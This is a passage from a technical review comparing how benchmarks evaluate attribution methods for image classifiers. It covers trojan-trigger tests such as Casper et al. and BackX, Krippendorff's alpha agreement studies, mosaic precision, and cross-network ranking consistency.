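The opposite also happened in one AlexNet example, where the rectangle matched the trigger almost perfectly but the few trigger pixels left outside it still caused the wrong answer. Part of the trigger was evidently enough for the network, which makes the "correct answer" for a map less clear. If any quarter of a square is enough, a map that marks one quarter may show what the network used just as accurately as a map that marks all four. The same difficulty arose with the dog whose ears and muzzle were each enough.

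### A comparison with an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test whether explanation tools help engineers find faults. They used planted triggers as faults with a known cause. Four of the triggers were pictures, 64 pixels wide, of a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. They stamped a trigger on one in every 3,000 training images, at random positions. They varied its colours, added noise and blurred its border so that the network could not just learn to respond to sharp edges. These four triggers worked on 92 to 98% of test images, and the network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

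In an appendix, they applied 16 attribution methods from the software library Captum to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with these triggers. For each of 100 images, they made a mask with the value 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. An attribution map's score was its pixel-by-pixel correlation with this mask. The control was a simple edge detector.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it slightly on average. The other ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backprop, did not. This is a poor result, because the images contained the trigger and the methods only had to mark it.

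However, some of the failures may come from the scoring. The trigger covers about 8% of the picture. A map that marks only a scattered tenth of the trigger's pixels has a correlation of just 0.30 with the mask, although every pixel it marks is correct. A map that marks a square containing the trigger and twice as wide scores 0.43. The correlation therefore favours maps made of compact blocks, much as blurring improves ROAR scores. Occlusion produces such blocks because it covers parts of the picture with a square window.

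The mask may also be too small. The green star changed the network's answer only on pictures of wallets, and the strawberry only on pictures of red wolves. A network with the strawberry trigger must respond to the strawberry and the wolf together, so a faithful map could mark both. If the 100 test images included such cases, marking the wolf counted as an error.

Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to handle small features, large features and sets of features badly, so its success here may not extend to other faults. They add that planted triggers produce unusually strong associations, which probably makes them easier to find than real faults. They therefore leave open how far a failure on this task counts against a method. A strong, compact patch also tests only one kind of cue, and a classifier that recognises forests by the texture of the whole picture relies on a different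 kind.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, began by setting out what a reliable benchmark should do:

- leave the classifier unchanged, so that the test applies to the network that the maps explain;
- keep the test images similar to the training images;
- supply a correct answer against which to check each map;
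- use a score that responds whenever the map changes.

Yang and colleagues scored benchmarks on four criteria, giving one point for each criterion fully met and half a point for each partly met. Deletion and insertion lost points for altering the images, and ROAR and DiffROAR lost points for replacing the network. None of these four benchmarks supplies a correct answer to check explanations against. Benchmarks based on removing pixels scored 2 or 2.5 out of 4, and Yang and colleagues gave their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5.

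The criteria identify real weaknesses, but the totals have little meaning because they weight every criterion equally and one benchmark's inventors assigned all the points. BackX leaves the classifier unchanged only in the sense that it uses the same network to produce and test the maps. That network was trained on stamped images, so any conclusion about an ordinary classifier assumes that attribution methods work equally well on both.

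### How BackX scores a map

BackX starts with a clean image $x$ and a stamped copy $\tilde{x}$. It computes a map of the stamped copy for the target class and selects the highest-ranked $k$ percent of the pixels. Let $S$ be 1 for these pixels and 0 for the rest. The benchmark restores them from the clean image:

$$\hat{x}=\tilde{x}\odot(1-S)+x\odot S$$

Nieradzik and colleagues restore pixels in the same way, but they start from an adversarial copy. With a trigger, the network has been trained on both clean and stamped images, so the starting image and the fully restored one both resemble its training data. Partly restored images may not, and Yang and colleagues concede that some distribution shift remains.

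One score is the attack success rate, the share of restored images that the network still assigns to the target class; lower is better. Another is trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels among those selected. A further score tests whether the restoration brings back the original class $y$ as well as suppressing the target class $\tilde{y}$. With $f_y$ and $f_{\tilde y}$ for the network's scores of the two classes, it uses the fractions

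$$r=\frac{f_y(\hat{x})-f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde{x})},\qquad s=\frac{f_{\tilde y}(\hat{x})-f_{\tilde y}(x)}{f_{\tilde y}(\tilde{x})-f_{\tilde y}(x)}$$

and averages $r^2+(1-s)^2$ over the images. Suppose the original class scores 10 on the clean image, 2 on the stamped one and 6 after restoration, so $r$ is 0.5. If the target class scores 0, 10 and 2 on the same three images, $s$ is 0.2, and the total is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. Complete restoration gives 2.

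Yang and colleagues designed this score to expose maps that resemble adversarial attacks, which might lower the target class's score without restoring the original class's. But the printed formula squares $r$, so a restoration that moves the original class's score in the wrong direction counts as much as an equal move in the right direction.

### Results with BackX

The experiments used trojaned ResNet-18 networks and three datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. The triggers included a half-transparent watermark and an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods, which they divided into three families: Grad-CAM and its relative FullGrad, methods based on a single gradient or an average of gradients, and variants of Integrated Gradients.

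Gradient methods tended to do best, while the variants of Integrated Gradients gave more consistent results across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses adversarial examples, located the watermark best. Grad-CAM and FullGrad generally did worse. All nine methods suppressed the target class better than they restored the original one. Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate.

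The settings also affected the results. Gradient methods did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution scores, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities rather than raw class scores. Yang and colleagues then chose settings for each family that had worked well on BackX. This helps each family do well, but it also tunes the methods to the benchmark.

They left out ImageNet when they tested invisible triggers, because restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to stop these triggers from working on that dataset. The networks trained there respond to the trigger only when most of it is present, whereas the AlexNet in Lin and colleagues' example responded to a few leftover pixels. Knowing where a trigger is therefore doesn't show how much of it a network needs in order to respond.

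Different methods did best in these trigger studies. LIME most often had the best recovery rate in the first, only Occlusion consistently did best in the second, and SmoothGrad and AGI located the trigger best in the third. BackX could not have confirmed the success of Occlusion or LIME, because Yang and colleagues excluded methods that alter the input, which they considered unreliable and computationally demanding. The kind of trigger probably matters too, since a solid patch suits maps made of blocks, whereas an invisible pattern spread over individual pixels suits maps that score each pixel separately.

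Researchers could test a removal benchmark more directly by scoring the same maps with the benchmark and with a planted cue, then comparing the two rankings. Domeniconi and colleagues did this with geometric shapes.

### Agreement from one image to the next

Without a known answer, researchers can still ask whether a benchmark agrees with itself and with others. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measured how far the judges agree with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

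$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy. It compared the plain gradient, gradient times image, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector. Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, in both orders, replacing them with either the average colour or random colours, and computed AOPC. They also computed faithfulness by removing pixels one at a time and correlating each pixel's importance with the resulting fall in confidence. The table shows alpha for each score.

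| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even at the highest alpha, 0.48, the rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. That value also depends on including the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Among the real attribution methods, alpha never exceeded 0.37.

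A low alpha is a serious problem for anyone deciding which map of a particular scan to trust, but it matters less when comparing averages. The average scores in this experiment had narrow confidence intervals because they covered 10,000 images, so the average ranking could be stable even though rankings differed between individual images. Some of these differences may also be correct, since an attribution method can be more faithful on some images than on others.

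A different problem was that the average rankings depended on the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times image and SHAP did best. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times image came last. The edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, but it does well in this order because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

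The negative scores that gradient times image and SHAP assign also contributed. With these scores, the reverse order starts with pixels that count against the predicted class. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and on such images removing these pixels apparently did more harm than good. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, methods with negative scores did better than a random order.

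Tomsett and colleagues then correlated the scores with each other across images. The correlation between the scores for the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They seem to be mistaken in treating a high value as agreement. A good map has a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a low AOPC when the least relevant are removed first. If the table uses the raw values, as it appears to, a positive correlation means that a map tends to do well in one order on the images where it does badly in the other. This is probably because removing any pixels disrupts some images more than others. By the same reasoning, the small negative correlations between faithfulness and the least-relevant-first order, from −0.09 to −0.22, indicate slight agreement. Their main conclusion still holds, since none of this suggests that the scores measure the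 same property.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one task, and that their results show only that such scores can be unreliable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes raising it by changing how the classifier is trained. This may help researchers who can choose how to train their network, but it does not make the scores more reliable for a network already in use.

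### A more reliable score

Fresz and colleagues obtained much higher values of alpha with a test that removes no pixels. They arranged two photographs from the target class and two from other classes in a two-by-two mosaic, then computed a map for the target class. The map's precision is the share of its positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. A map that does not depend on the class should score about 0.5.

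They tested eight explanation methods, one of which, B-cos, requires a specially built network. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, alpha for precision was 0.71 with ResNet-50. It rose to 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, which are easy to tell apart. With VGG-11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6 on every dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Tomsett and colleagues because the methods and networks differ, but they show that agreement between images isn't always low.

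The measures were reliable but usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues also computed specificity, the share of the scores on the other photographs that is negative. B-cos had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because it assigns hardly any negative scores.

Precision also depends on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. If a mosaic for the wolf classifier contains two wolves and a snowy mountain, a faithful map would mark the snow on the mountain and lose precision. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map whose only positive pixel is on a target photograph would get a perfect score.

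### Agreement across networks and datasets

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* tests whether a ranking of attribution methods from one experiment holds in another. Its experiments cover eight methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101, satellite images and photographs of places. Not every network was paired with every dataset, which left 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order.

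For the detailed comparison, the researchers used three networks and three datasets, and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. They found strong correlations in 2 of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, in 5 of 18 when they changed only the dataset, and in none of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders. They also tried ROAD on four combinations and found no strong correlations. The rankings were stable only within a single training run, where they hardly changed between the 100th and 200th pass through the data.

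The limit of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method falls from first to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation drops to 0.76. Many of the rankings may therefore have been fairly similar, but a researcher choosing a method would still care about this kind of change at the top.

In 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues extended such comparisons to transformers and medical images in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They tested 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The images came from ImageNet and ten medical collections, including CT scans, skin photographs and ultrasound. They used only images that the network classified correctly.

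Their six scores include deletion and insertion. Two more, PIC and AIC, restore the most important regions of a blurred picture and track the network's confidence and its accuracy. Infidelity measures how badly the map predicts the effect of adding noise to the image, and sensitivity measures how much the map itself changes when the image changes slightly. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

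| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | PIC (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.724 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.545 | 0.196 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.401 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.624 | 0.000 |
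| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.477 |

Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and the worst deletion score. The rank correlation between insertion and deletion scores across the methods is −0.15 for ResNet-50, 0.46 for ViT-Base and 0.19 for CLIP. The choice of network affects how closely the two scores agree, as well as which method scores best.

Kowsar and colleagues averaged each method's ranks on the six scores. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM led. Occlusion came first on CLIP. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans. They conclude that researchers should choose an attribution method to suit the network and the type of image.

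That conclusion fits the other studies, but the paper's guide to particular methods should be used with caution. PIC and AIC are meant to measure different things, but the supplement gives identical values for both in many rows, so the average may count one score twice. The average ranks also differ between the main paper and the supplement. For CLIP on ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranks first in the main paper, with an average rank of 2.83, but the supplement gives it 5.50 and puts another method first.

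On ImageNet, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop have identical insertion, deletion and PIC scores on both ViT-Base and CLIP. The two methods differ only in how they treat ReLU, a common building block that these transformers do not use, so their maps are probably the same. The main paper nevertheless gives them average ranks of 5.83 and 7.50 on CLIP. This difference gives a rough idea of the noise in the ranks, and several of the recommendations rely on smaller differences.

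Kowsar and colleagues attribute the contrast between ViT-Base and CLIP to training because, they say, both networks have the same design and use 32-pixel patches. But the supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, so patch size may also have contributed.

### Interpreting disagreement

Two scores that both measured faithfulness accurately would rank the same maps in the same order. If their rankings keep differing by more than noise can explain, the scores do not both measure faithfulness accurately. This disagreement alone cannot show which score is inaccurate, or whether both are.

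The two scores can also disagree without either being wrong. In the linear example with three features, setting features to zero and searching for the smallest attack gave opposite rankings because they measure different properties of the same function.

Agreement has the same limitation, because two scores can share a bias. This also affects attempts to settle the matter by combining results. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* proposes a combined score called Meta-Rank. If method $p$ ranks above method $q$ in a share $P$ of the 26 combinations, the difference between their scores $\kappa$ should be

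$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

So a method that wins 20 of its 26 comparisons with another should lead it by $\log(20/6)$, or about 1.2. Gradient times image came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to Gradient times image winning about 56% of the time, which is nearly a tie. Deconvolution came last with −3.97.

The researchers expect the bias from removing pixels to even out as the number of combinations grows. This would happen if the bias favoured different methods on different datasets. But all 26 combinations test convolutional networks by removing pixels, and adding more of them would not average out a bias they all share.

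Casper and colleagues' trigger test removes no pixels, so it offers an outside check on the two leading methods, Gradient times image and Integrated Gradients. Both were among the ten methods that failed to beat the edge detector. That result does not prove Meta-Rank wrong, because the trigger test is itself biased toward compact maps. Repeating the test with scattered triggers would show how much of the two methods' failure comes from that bias.
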